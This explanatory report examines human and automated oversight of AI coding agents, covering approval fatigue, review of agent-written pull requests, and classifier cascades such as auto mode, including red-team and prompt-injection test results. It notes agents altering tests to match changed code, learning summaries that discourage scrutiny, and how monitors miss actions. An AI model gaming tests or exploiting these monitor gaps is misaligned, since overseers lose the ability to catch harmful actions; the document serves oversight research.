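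The most direct evidence about AI agents comes from an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

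The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 (89%). The testers' block rate fell from about 17% for dangerous commands that appeared early in a session to about 5% for those that came after 50 or more prompts. The check's rate stayed flat.

The check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers blocked 6 that the check allowed. It follows that both blocked 137 and neither blocked 110. Adding the testers' decisions to the check's would have raised the number of blocked commands only from 937 to 943. If their mistakes had been independent, testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands the check missed, so both probably tended to miss the same commands.

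The testers had little reason to care, since they were not working on their own projects and would have lost nothing if a folder was deleted. That probably lowered the catch rate, though knowing that they were being evaluated may have raised it. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% is a difference between groups of testers. If faster testers saw more prompts before the dangerous one, the group that saw it later would include more fast clickers, and repetition would explain only part of the fall.

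Anthropic was also testing its own product and announced in the same article that the check would become the default. The software developer Simon Willison, commenting on Anthropic's results, agreed that constant prompts don't keep people safe, but wanted independent confirmation of the company's claims about resisting malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files.

Data from real projects point the same way. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained severe harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those using the automated check. A model graded the sessions, and users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work. But these users had something to lose, and they still missed serious mistakes.

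Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. They will evidently refuse an agent when a question seems worth their attention, though people often reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because it is dangerous.

Many users avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts off, and 62% of users have at some point turned prompts off or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval. People accept this setting because they would otherwise face hundreds of prompts a session.

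### When people expect trouble

People catch far more threats when they are looking for them. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) describes a browser game in which players approved or denied an agent's commands against the clock. Players knew that some commands were attacks, and about 34% were. Across 409,000 decisions, the average player caught two-thirds of the threats.

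Some of that success came from indiscriminate blocking. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking at most a fifth of the safe commands. Players missed 12% of blatantly destructive commands, but 65% of players approved `npm run analyze`, which looked ordinary but ran a script that sent data to an outside server. The script's contents were visible in the log just above the prompt.

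A smaller study suggests that reducing the number of prompts is not enough to improve judgment. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through 18 simulated actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of those that went too far. When a model approved 8 harmless actions and left people the other 10, they blocked 53.9%, a difference that could be due to chance.

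A third group set standing rules in advance, mostly choosing to have the assistant ask each time. They saw about 11 prompts each and blocked only 40% of the overreach, mainly because they approved the unrequested actions when asked. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, and some of the unrequested actions were mild, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight. The study is therefore better evidence about short sessions than about a developer's fifth hour of work.

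### Why people miss rare cases

Radiologists face a similar problem, because nearly all the screening mammograms they read are normal. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms showing cancer and 50 normal ones to a hospital's ordinary work over nine months, slowly enough that only about 1% of all cases showed cancer. The 14 radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six of them later read all 100 cases in one sitting, with cancer in half the cases, they missed 12%.

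The settings differed in more than how rare cancer was, since the radiologists also knew the second reading was an experiment. But they should have been more careful with real patients, and the second reading took about three hours, long enough that tiredness could have made them less accurate. In that reading, all six radiologists found seven of the 15 cancers missed in ordinary work.

Psychologists distinguish two possible reasons why reviewers miss more harmful cases when those cases are rare. Reviewers may become worse at telling harmful cases from harmless ones, or they may demand stronger evidence before objecting. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare, people demanded much stronger evidence, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not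 reliably change. Professionals showed no significant advantage over novices. Small studies tended to report larger effects, which suggests that publication bias may exaggerate the average.

A simple model shows why demanding more evidence can be reasonable. Suppose a reviewer's impression of each case is a number that varies with a standard deviation of 1, around 0 for harmless cases and around *d* for harmful ones. If a share *p* of cases is harmful and a miss is *R* times as bad as a false alarm, the reviewer keeps the total cost lowest by objecting to cases above

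*d*/2 + (1/*d*) × ln[(1 − *p*)/(*pR*)].

A reviewer with *d* = 2 who treats both errors as equally bad misses 16% of harmful cases when half of all cases are harmful. When 1% are harmful, the same reviewer misses 90% of them and objects to only one harmless case in 2,000. If the reviewer instead treats a miss as 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the miss rate at 1% falls to 26%, but the reviewer objects to 9% of harmless cases. A developer who wants to finish a task notices the disruption from every false alarm immediately, but may never experience the harm from a miss.

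The threshold determines how rare harm is in the queue. In the earlier worked example, the harmful share of reviewed cases rose with the threshold. This is one reason to set a higher threshold, since a lower one adds mostly harmless cases, and reviewers may then miss harmful actions they would have caught in a shorter, riskier list.

*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that in the original laboratory study, misses rose from 7% to 30% as targets fell from half of all images to 1%. It also found that intrinsic motivation reduces this effect, which is another reason to expect Anthropic's paid testers to do worse than people protecting their own work. The laboratory results may overstate the problem for agents, because Caruso and colleagues found a larger effect when people learned after every decision whether they had been right, and reviewers of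 agent actions seldom find out.

### Tiredness, habit and clutter

"Approval fatigue" has several causes, which call for different remedies. A break can help a tired reviewer, but one who has stopped reading because the last fifty prompts looked the same needs different prompts. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tried to separate such causes using records of 112 primary care clinicians and almost 1.3 million on-screen reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations.

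Clinicians were 30% less likely to act on a given reminder for each additional reminder per visit. They were also 10% less likely to act for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient. But clinicians who saw more patients did not ignore more reminders, and responses to six newly introduced reminders did not decline over the following months. In this setting, the number of reminders per visit and how often they were repeated mattered more than the total amount of work.

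This finding fits poorly with the idea that each review uses up part of a fixed supply of attention. It doesn't refute that idea, because the study compared clinicians' average rates and could not show whether anyone tired late in the afternoon. The finding does suggest that an organisation should remove near-identical requests before trying to reduce the daily total.

Software developers interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure, so repeated approval may reflect habit more than trust. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) found that 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code approved 30.1% of it in the first half of their reviews and 36.8% in the second, when they also left fewer comments. The agents may have improved in the meantime, which would justify some of the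 extra approvals.

Asking reviewers whether they are still paying attention is not a reliable check. In interviews with 12 people about their everyday use of AI, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that people often did not notice when their oversight lapsed.

### A model of a tiring reviewer

Turan works out what fatigue would imply for the choice of threshold. In the model, a reviewer is perfectly reliable for the first *C* reviews and then gets steadily worse. After *ℓ* reviews, the chance of catching a dangerous action is

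*r*(*ℓ*) = max[0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*)].

With *C* = 25, the reviewer catches 80% of dangerous actions after 35 reviews and only 20% after 65 or more. Turan applied this to the 125 test actions described earlier, 83 of which needed a person's attention, and varied the threshold. A high threshold lets dangerous actions run without review, while a low one sends the reviewer so many actions that they become too tired to notice the dangerous ones.

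| Reviews before reliability falls (*C*) | Best escalation rate | Danger let through at that rate | Danger let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer does more work but stops less harm when every action is escalated than when 64% are. Escalating everything lets through 57% of the danger, compared with 42% when 64% of actions are escalated.

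Turan acknowledges that this curve is assumed, not fitted to data from people. A different slope or floor would change the best escalation rate, and if reviewers tired slowly enough, it would be best to escalate every action. Turan also assumes that a fresh reviewer never errs, but Anthropic's testers missed more than four-fifths of dangerous commands even early on. The experiment supports the direction of the curve, but two averages from different groups of people cannot establish its shape.

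The result also depends on the order of the cases, because harmless cases make review worse in the model only if the reviewer reads them before dangerous ones. By the same formula, a reviewer with *C* = 25 who read all 125 actions in perfect order of danger would let through about 37%, compared with 42% at the best escalation rate in the table. People reading logs after the fact can sort them roughly this way, but at an approval gate the requests arrive one at a time and an agent is waiting for each answer.

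The idea of building fatigue into the routing rule comes from FALCON, a system that Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, trained to divide image-classification tasks between software and a person. Their simulated person improves during a short warm-up and then declines. After *n* cases, accuracy in the second phase is

*w*base + (*w*peak − *w*base)/(1 + e^(*k*(*n* − *m*))),

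where *w*peak and *w*base are the highest and lowest accuracy, *k* is the steepness of the decline and *m* is its midpoint. In one of their examples, applied to a session of 100 cases, accuracy peaks at 100% after 5 cases, falls to 85% by about the 38th and approaches 70%.

FALCON bases each decision on the image and the number of cases the person has already handled, and it keeps the person's total workload between a lower and an upper limit. On four sets of images, it was more accurate than methods that assume a person's performance stays constant, at every division of the work tested. The humans were simulated using the same type of curve and never recovered within a session, so the gain with real people is unknown.

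If such a rule were applied to agent oversight, the branch deletion might go to a person at nine in the morning and run without review at four in the afternoon, although its risk is the same. An organisation that wants risk to determine what gets reviewed would send the afternoon case to a fresh reviewer instead.

### When fewer escalations are safer

Fatigue provides a safety argument for limiting escalations, which is stronger than an argument from cost. Suppose an additional case has a probability *t* of being harmful, and reviewers catch a share *r* of the harmful cases they see. Escalating it adds *tr* expected catches. If it also lowers the catch rate for the rest of the queue by *δ*, and the rest contains *H* harmful cases, it loses *Hδ*. Escalating the case improves safety only if

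*tr* > *Hδ*.

In the worked example at a million actions a day, ten reviewers read the 1,000 riskiest actions, of which about 330 are harmful. If a manager lowered the threshold and gave the same ten people 2,000 cases, about 400 would be harmful. The team would stop more harmful actions only if its catch rate fell by less than about 17%. Each reviewer would read 200 cases a day instead of 100, with half the time for each, so a larger fall is quite possible.

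A company can therefore defend a limit on how many escalations each reviewer handles without mentioning its budget, but it can't use the same argument to limit the number of reviewers. U.S. Bank could have used it to refuse to give its 30 investigators more alerts, but not to refuse to hire more investigators. An organisation that relies on this argument should also be able to show that its reviewers' catch rate falls as their caseload rises, because it has an interest in believing that it does.

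Someone who wants a harmful action approved can also raise reviewers' load on purpose.

### Designing the work around the reviewer

Mitchell and colleagues object to treating the reviewer's limits as fixed. They argue that current agent systems put people in a role that wears down the abilities it needs, so that "oversight degrades the overseer". They draw on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 called it an irony of automation that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets at handling its failures. On this view, fewer escalations can also be a problem, because a developer who rarely examines the code will struggle to judge the few requests that still arrive.

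Mitchell and colleagues also describe the risk of a feedback loop, though they don't report observing one. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agents may learn to write confident summaries that discourage close reading.

They want developers and employers to design tools and working conditions around the reviewer. An interface could have reviewers record their own judgment before they see the agent's recommendation, or group related actions so reviewers can judge them together. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks and have them regularly do the underlying work without AI. They could also stop rewarding reviewers for volume and bar people from granting approvals they benefit from. A developer supervising a personal coding agent doesn't meet that last condition, because the same person grants the approvals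 and benefits from them.

Better approval prompts can help. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) compared several versions of an approval request. Participants approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests with a conventional prompt and 29 of 120 with one that set out the consequences of the action. Approvals of legitimate requests also fell, from 92% to 86%. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organizing the same facts by consequence instead of as a chronological log seemed to help slightly more, but that difference could be chance.

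More informative prompts may take longer to read. In that study, the share of unsafe requests that people stopped rose from 45% to 76%, so if all cases are equally risky, a team could spend almost 1.7 times as long on each review and still stop as much harm per hour. But half of the requests in the study were unsafe, far more than in normal work, and the advantage might shrink after reviewers have seen hundreds of harmless ones.

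Mitchell and colleagues accept that better tools alone are not enough, since no interface removes the tiredness of a long session. Some of their proposals are untested on agents, and breaks, rotation and slower reviews all reduce the number of cases a team can finish. Without more staff, these changes would raise a threshold set by review capacity. That may be worthwhile, since the lower number of cases would more accurately reflect how many the team can review properly.

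An organisation can measure its reviewers' catch rate by planting known errors in the queue, as Evans and colleagues did with mammograms. About 60 planted cases are enough to measure an 80% catch rate to within ten percentage points. A team doing 1,000 reviews a day could collect that many in six days if 1% of its cases were planted. Comparing catch rates early and late in shifts would take roughly twice as many planted cases, and would replace Turan's assumed curve with a measured one. Planted cases might also counter reviewers' tendency to miss more errors when errors are rare, a remedy that *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* investigates.

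Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that employers could turn it into a performance score. They suggest that a reviewer who misses a planted test case should get a break, a different task or retraining.

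## What happened to code review when agents began writing the code

Programmers reviewed each other's work long before AI agents arrived, and much of that review is public. To change a shared project, a developer opens a pull request, which contains the proposed edits, a description, and a discussion. Another developer reads the edits, comments on them, and either merges them into the project or rejects them. A pull request is therefore an approval gate, but an agent can start other work while its code awaits review, so nothing limits the length of the queue.

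A reviewer is meant to look for bugs and security holes, check that the tests would catch a failure, and ask whether the project should have the change. Review also teaches the rest of the team how the code works. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) adds that a pull request records who proposed and approved a change, and lets outsiders offer improvements. Agents make review harder because most tools discard an agent's reasoning once the code is written. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) quotes a developer who felt like "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code".

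### Who reads agents' pull requests

Most research on the subject uses public projects on GitHub. In July 2025, the AIDev dataset contained 456,535 pull requests by coding agents, according to *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025). A later version contained 932,791, according to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026). By June 2026, GitHub reported that agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month.

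Human review of merged agent pull requests became more common as their numbers grew. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) draws on the pull request histories of 2,860 projects that had used agents. In mid-2025, more than half of the agent pull requests that these projects merged had no human review. By February 2026, the share had fallen to about 12%, close to the 14% for pull requests written by people.

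But these figures count a check by the person who set the agent to work as review. Averaged across projects over the whole period, 34.5% of merged agent pull requests had no human review, and in another 40.1% the only person involved was the one who submitted the code. No second person looked at about three-quarters of merged agent pull requests, compared with about half of human ones.

This is a decline if the agent counts as a tool, because its operator is then checking their own work. If the agent counts as the author, the operator is an independent reader, and agent code gets more independent review than human code does. The first view seems more realistic for an operator who wants the task finished, though that operator is at least reading code they didn't write.

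Other studies give very different rates. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that agent pull requests were slightly more likely to be reviewed than human ones in the same projects, at 71% against 65%. But in 58% of the reviewed cases all the reviewers were themselves agents, so people reviewed only about 30% of agent pull requests. By contrast, *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), which covers popular projects (at least 500 stars), found that all but 11% of 11,048 closed agent pull requests had a human comment. The studies covered different projects and counted different things as review.

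The records can also understate or overstate how much code people review. Treude and Baltes point out that a developer may review code in a conversation with an agent, which leaves no comment on the pull request. At the financial technology company described in *Who Approved This?* (2026), agents act through employees' accounts, so an approval under a person's name is weaker evidence that a person read anything.

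A project can review most changes and still look at each one less closely. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examines open-source projects from 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of merged pull requests without detected AI use, the same share as in early 2024. The rate for those with detected AI use was typically 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when each contributor counted equally. Among accounts that submitted pull requests in bulk, the review rate was below 30%.

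The number of comments per thousand lines of reviewed code fell much further. By June 2026 it was 36% of its early 2024 level for code with detected AI use and 46% for the rest. Over the same period, the typical regular contributor submitted 183% more code. Multiplying these figures suggests that each contributor's code drew about as many comments as before, or slightly more, spread over almost three times as many lines. This rough result is what one would expect if reviewers had a fixed amount of attention.

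Fewer comments per line could also mean that the code had fewer faults, or that automated tools had already caught the trivial ones. The fall in comments on code without detected AI use doesn't rule out either explanation, because much AI use leaves no trace.

### Time in review and defects afterwards

Agents' code moves through review faster than people's. Agarwal and colleagues found that the median time to merge an agent's pull request rose from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to two to three hours by early 2026, while the median for human pull requests rose from about five hours to eight. The wait grew proportionally more for agent code as more of it was getting human review, so some of the delay probably came from additional scrutiny.

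*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) examines 37,623 pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025, some by agents and some by people. Of the five agents it covers, Claude Code had the longest median wait for a first human review, at 12.6 hours.

None of these datasets records how many minutes a reviewer spends reading. The closest measure in the research is the number of rounds of exchange between reviewer and author. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds when the code was AI-generated.

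The most quoted figures on review time come from Faros AI, which sells software for measuring developers' productivity. It followed 22,000 developers and compared the periods when their organisations used AI least and most. The median time in review rose by 441.5%, and the number of pull requests merged without any review rose by 31.3%. The time in review probably includes hours when nobody was reading. The rise in unreviewed merges might also reflect an increase in merges overall, or reviews that moved into agent conversations.

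The evidence on defects is mixed. *Not All Agents Are Equal* reports that developers reversed 6.1% of the changes written by OpenAI's Codex agent, about half the rate for human changes. Agent code was also less likely to contain warning signs of security problems, such as passwords written into the code. But developers reverse a change only if someone notices a problem, and the results varied between agents.

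Vendors report worse results. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, examined 470 pull requests and found 1.7 times as many problems in the AI-assisted ones as in the human ones. Faros AI reported that incidents per pull request more than tripled as organisations adopted AI. Agents' pull requests in its data were 51% larger on average, which could explain part of the increase. CodeRabbit counted faults in the submitted code and Faros AI counted failures in companies' systems, so neither figure directly contradicts the research on reversals.

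### How open-source maintainers responded

Open-source projects invite strangers to submit code, and a small group of maintainers decides what to accept. Writing a contribution used to take enough work to discourage careless ones. Ghostty, a program for typing commands to a computer, changed its rules because agents had removed this "natural effort-based backpressure".

Suppose a project pays $1,000 for each valid report of a security bug. If a report takes $200 of someone's time to write, it is worth sending only if it has at least a 20% chance of being valid. If an agent can write one for $1, a 0.1% chance is enough. The maintainers still have to investigate every report, so they can spend far more time on reports than the bugs are worth. The curl project, which develops a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying for reports.

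The table compares the main responses. Most of the examples come from Treude and Baltes's review of 50 documents by companies, maintainers and developers.

| Response | Example | Problem it solves | Good submissions it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing intake | Ladybird, a web browser project, accepts code only from its maintainers | Maintainers no longer have to read strangers' code | Every outside fix, however good |
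| Requiring an introduction | Ghostty automatically closes pull requests from people no maintainer has vouched for | Bulk submissions from unknown accounts | First attempts by capable people who know nobody there |
| Capping open requests | GitHub lets projects limit open pull requests from people without editing rights | Queues that outsiders can fill without limit | Useful fixes submitted after the limit is reached |
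| Restricting AI-written changes | Rust, a programming language, accepts them only if disclosed, agreed in advance and noncritical | Unwanted changes, and AI-written changes to critical code | Correct but unplanned fixes, and any to critical code |
| Ending payment | curl no longer pays for bug reports | Reports sent on the small chance of a reward | Careful work by researchers who need the income |
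| Screening by AI | Osmani has agents sort incoming pull requests by risk before deciding what to merge | Too little time to read everything closely | Good changes that the agent wrongly marks as poor |

Nobody has measured how many good submissions projects lose by restricting pull requests. Treude and Baltes plan to compare projects that restricted them with similar projects that didn't. They suggest that restrictions may give newcomers fewer chances to make the visible contributions that maintainers have used to judge them. Zed, which makes a code editor, stopped using pull requests for one of its projects but still accepts them for the editor because its founder did not want to "strand contributors".

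The loss may be smaller than it would have been before agents. OpenAI accepts no outside code for Codex because its staff can easily write the code with Codex. If maintainers can generate a fix in minutes, a good description of the problem may be more useful to them than a stranger's solution. The founder of jPOS, a payment software project, has proposed that outsiders submit agent instructions, which maintainers would refine and run. Treude and Baltes found no project that reported doing this.

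Most of these rules ration review by who submitted the change. A contributor's reputation partly indicates risk, but a stranger's one-line correction may be safer than a trusted contributor's rewrite of the login system. Rust's rule comes closer to matching review to risk because it depends partly on what the code does. Osmani's screening does too, if the agent judges risk well. *The End of Code Review* (2026) proposes going further, with agents doing most reviews and people approving high-risk changes, new designs and code for which someone must be legally accountable.

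A shortage of reviewers in an open-source project harms contributors rather than users, because a pull request that nobody reads is normally not merged. In a hand-checked sample of rejected agent pull requests that Osmani cites, 38% failed because reviewers had abandoned them. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites another study in which most rejected agent pull requests were closed without any comment on the code. Inside a company, the person running the agent may also have the right to merge its work, so a shortage of reviewers can let unread code into the software.

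### Anthropic's staff as managers of agents

Companies rarely publish figures on how their staff supervise agents, but Anthropic did so in October 2026. According to Wilmers and colleagues, its employees increasingly do "meta-work", such as building tools to monitor agents. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that meta-work rose from 10% to 22% of employees' interactive sessions.

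Meta-work includes more than checking. According to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the report, an automated classifier labeled a sample of 2,000 one-line chat summaries. Its meta-work category covered reviewing for other agents, planning for them, writing reusable instructions, and documenting ways of working. A rise of 12 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance in a sample of that size, but the time spent checking could have grown by much more or much less than meta-work as a whole. The figure is also a share of sessions, not of working hours.

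*Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) notes that someone in engineering or research would need 424 hours to read what their agents produce in a week. A person who did nothing but read for 40 hours would get through 9% of it. Much of that output is probably intermediate work that nobody needs to read, but somebody still has to identify the part that matters. The agents give little help with this. One engineer compared them to children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as for a bleeding finger.

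Agents also spent about 80% of session time waiting for a person. This shows that people's attention limits how much agents do. It doesn't show whether the code gets a careful review, because an agent may be waiting while its operator studies its work or while the operator is in a meeting.

Anthropic found no difference between agent and human code in how often staff later deleted or reversed it. The comparison matched code that the same person had added to the same part of the project in the same month. But if reviewers had become less thorough with all code, both kinds would have gotten worse, and this comparison would not show it.

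Data from one company, Anthropic, can show that staff may reach a point where they can read only a small part of what their agents write, but not how common this is. Anthropic also sells the agents, tripled in size within a year, and did not release the raw data.

### Whether scrutiny followed risk

Projects do seem to have considered risk when deciding which agent changes to review. Among the projects in Agarwal and colleagues' data that merged some code unreviewed, 69% of agents' changes to tests had no human review, compared with 41% of changes that reorganised existing code and 25% of bug fixes. The rates for human-written code varied much less, from 8% to 14%.

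Osmani advises reading agents' changes to tests more carefully than their changes to code, because an agent may change what a program does and then alter the test to match. A project that saves time by skipping test changes, on the grounds that a faulty test doesn't directly break the product, may therefore weaken its check on the riskier code changes.

Reviewers probably began reading all code less closely. In Bodkin and colleagues' data, comments per line fell by more than half whether or not there were signs of AI use, and the accounts that submitted the most were the least likely to get a review. The volume of submitted code explains both results more simply than risk does.

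*Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) offers similar evidence. It used information available when a pull request opened, such as its size and description, to predict whether the project would accept the change, how many comments it would get, and how long it would take to merge. The predictions were very good for acceptance but much weaker for comments and merge time. The paper suggests that reviewers' availability and each team's habits play a major role. Size and wording are crude measures of risk, so the result doesn't prove that reviewers ignored risk.

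None of these studies scored the risk of individual changes. A project could get a more direct answer from its own records by comparing how closely people reviewed changes to its login code in busy and quiet weeks.

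## Putting AI reviewers in front of human ones

An organisation that can't hire enough reviewers can use software to screen actions before people review them. The checks usually form a cascade, in which each stage lets through the actions it classifies as safe and passes the rest to a slower, more expensive stage. Fixed rules come first, then a cheap classifier, then a stronger model, and finally a person.

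When an AI reviewer checks an agent's actions first, few may reach a person. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 actions at OpenAI by its coding agent, Codex. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted environment where the agent may work freely, and ran without review. The other 720 would previously have interrupted a person. A reviewing model approved 713 of them and denied 7. After 4 of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other 3 it stopped to ask the user.

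Interruptions fell from 720 to 3, a 240-fold reduction, but this is a one-off gain. If the proportions hold, users will face 720 interruptions again when their agents take 2.4 million actions. At tenfold growth a year, they would reach that number in less than two and a half years.

### Why false alarms have to become rarer

A check with a 1% false-alarm rate produces 100 needless escalations in 10,000 harmless actions and 10,000 in a million. If people have time for only *K* false alarms a day and agents take *N* harmless actions a day, the false-alarm rate can't exceed *K*/*N*. With fixed staff, that limit halves each time the number of harmless actions doubles.

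The simplest way to lower the rate is to raise the amount of evidence the check requires, but it will then miss more harmful actions. We can roughly estimate how many with the bell-curve model used earlier for a human reviewer. Setting the separation *d* between harmless and harmful actions to 3.6 reproduces the error rates given earlier for Claude Code's automated check, 0.4% for false alarms and 17% for misses.

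| Harmless actions a day | False-alarm rate that gives 100 needless escalations | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 10% |
| 100,000 | 0.1% | 30% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 54% |

The last row is only a rough guide because the assumed bell curve is least trustworthy at very low rates. Keeping misses at 10% in that row would take a separation of about 5. This requires a check that is better at telling the two kinds of action apart, because changing the setting doesn't affect the separation.

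A second stage can provide some of this improvement. In Anthropic's check, the quick filter described earlier answers without reasoning, and the same model then reasons step by step about whatever the filter flagged. The filter flags 850 of 10,000 harmless actions and about 93 of 100 dangerous ones. The second stage then blocks 40 of the harmless actions and 83 of the dangerous ones. Under the bell-curve model, a filter working alone and tuned to raise only 40 false alarms would miss about 41 of the 100 dangerous actions, compared with 17 for the two stages together.

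In a cascade like this, an action stays blocked only if every stage flags it. The catch rate is therefore

*c*₁ × *c*₂ × … × *c*ₙ,

where *c*ᵢ is the share of dangerous actions reaching stage *i* that it flags. For Anthropic's two stages, this is 93.4% × 88.9%, or 83%. If a person then reviewed every block and upheld 80% of the correct ones, the catch rate would drop to 66%. Another stage of this kind can only lower the catch rate, and its benefit is fewer false alarms. The fixed rules at the front count as a stage too. If they let through a tenth of dangerous actions, the 83% becomes 75%.

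Each stage's rate has to be measured on the actions that the earlier stages passed on. Multiplying rates measured separately on a common test set gives the wrong answer if the stages tend to miss the same actions.

### How auto mode works

Anthropic calls the Claude Code version of this system auto mode, and its *Choose a permission mode* lists it as the starting mode for interactive terminal sessions. The classifier examines shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools and changes to files outside the project. It comes with more than twenty blocking rules, which cover actions such as destroying or leaking data, weakening security, searching for usable passwords, and skipping the checks on shared systems. Users can add exceptions and list the servers they trust. The classifier should refuse some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address, even if the user asks for them.

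The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic left out the explanations so that an agent couldn't use them to talk the classifier into a bad decision, and left out the tool output because it may contain malicious instructions. But this means that if the agent cancels job 123, the classifier can't check whether that number came from a search or the agent invented it.

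A blocked agent can try another route, but after three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. If no user is present, it ends the run instead.

At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent would take about 5,000 harmless actions to collect twenty mistaken blocks, so false alarms alone will rarely bring a person back. The session returns to manual approval after twenty blocks, however minor, so a single blocked attempt to destroy a production database would not bring in a person unless the agent chose to ask. In Anthropic's account of three incidents inside the company, one of which would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of processors, the agent either found a safer path or checked with the user.

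### Red-team tests and figures from real use

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used the successful ones to strengthen the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the project, such as whether a repository is public. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

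Across all the attacks, including those Anthropic had worked on, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. If the unseen attacks also started at 12%, their miss rate would have fallen to just under 8%, so the improvement doesn't seem to depend on familiar attacks. Anthropic warns against applying the 7% to ordinary use, because the attacks were more malicious than anything its agent does unprompted.

Another outside evaluator, Trajectory Labs, tested whether instructions hidden in web pages and files could hijack an agent. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against recent Claude models with no check, so most of the protection came from the models themselves. The test is more informative about OpenAI's reviewer, which cut the success rate against one OpenAI model from 19% to 5.8%. Anthropic commissioned the test, and the evaluators had developed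 the attacks against an older Claude model.

The figures from real use are harder to interpret. Among the sessions Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 2.4% of auto sessions and 6.3% of manual sessions contained serious unrequested harm. Harm counted as serious if it scored at least 7 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is about the level of deleting rows from a production database.

These rates depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose 10,000 sessions of each type include six with serious harm, so the two modes are equally safe. If the systems flag 250 auto sessions and 95 manual ones, including all the harmful ones, the rates are 2.4% and 6.3%. Anthropic's article doesn't give the share of sessions flagged in each mode. If the systems flagged auto sessions less often than manual ones, auto mode's real advantage would be larger than it looks.

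Users also choose the mode to suit the task. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's website, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode and checks each step by hand when working on live infrastructure. If many people do this, more of the work that could cause serious harm happens in manual sessions, which makes auto mode look safer than it is. But Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the old default, so an auto session may contain many more actions that could go wrong. Randomly assigning sessions to the two modes would remove the first problem, and counting harms per 10,000 actions would remove the second.

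### Why an independent test found an 81% miss rate

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) was the first independent evaluation of auto mode. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, contains 128 requests for routine operations work, such as cancelling a job or cleaning up branches. Each request has a clear goal but an unclear target, scope or level of risk. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised (margin of error 74% to 87%). Anthropic had reported 17%. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap to a different kind of work and don't regard the two results as contradictory.

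Some of the gap comes from actions the classifier never examined. About 37% of the actions that changed something were edits inside the project, which auto mode allows without a check. The classifier caught 30% of the unauthorised actions it examined, while the whole system caught 19% of all unauthorised actions, so about 64% of them must have reached the classifier.

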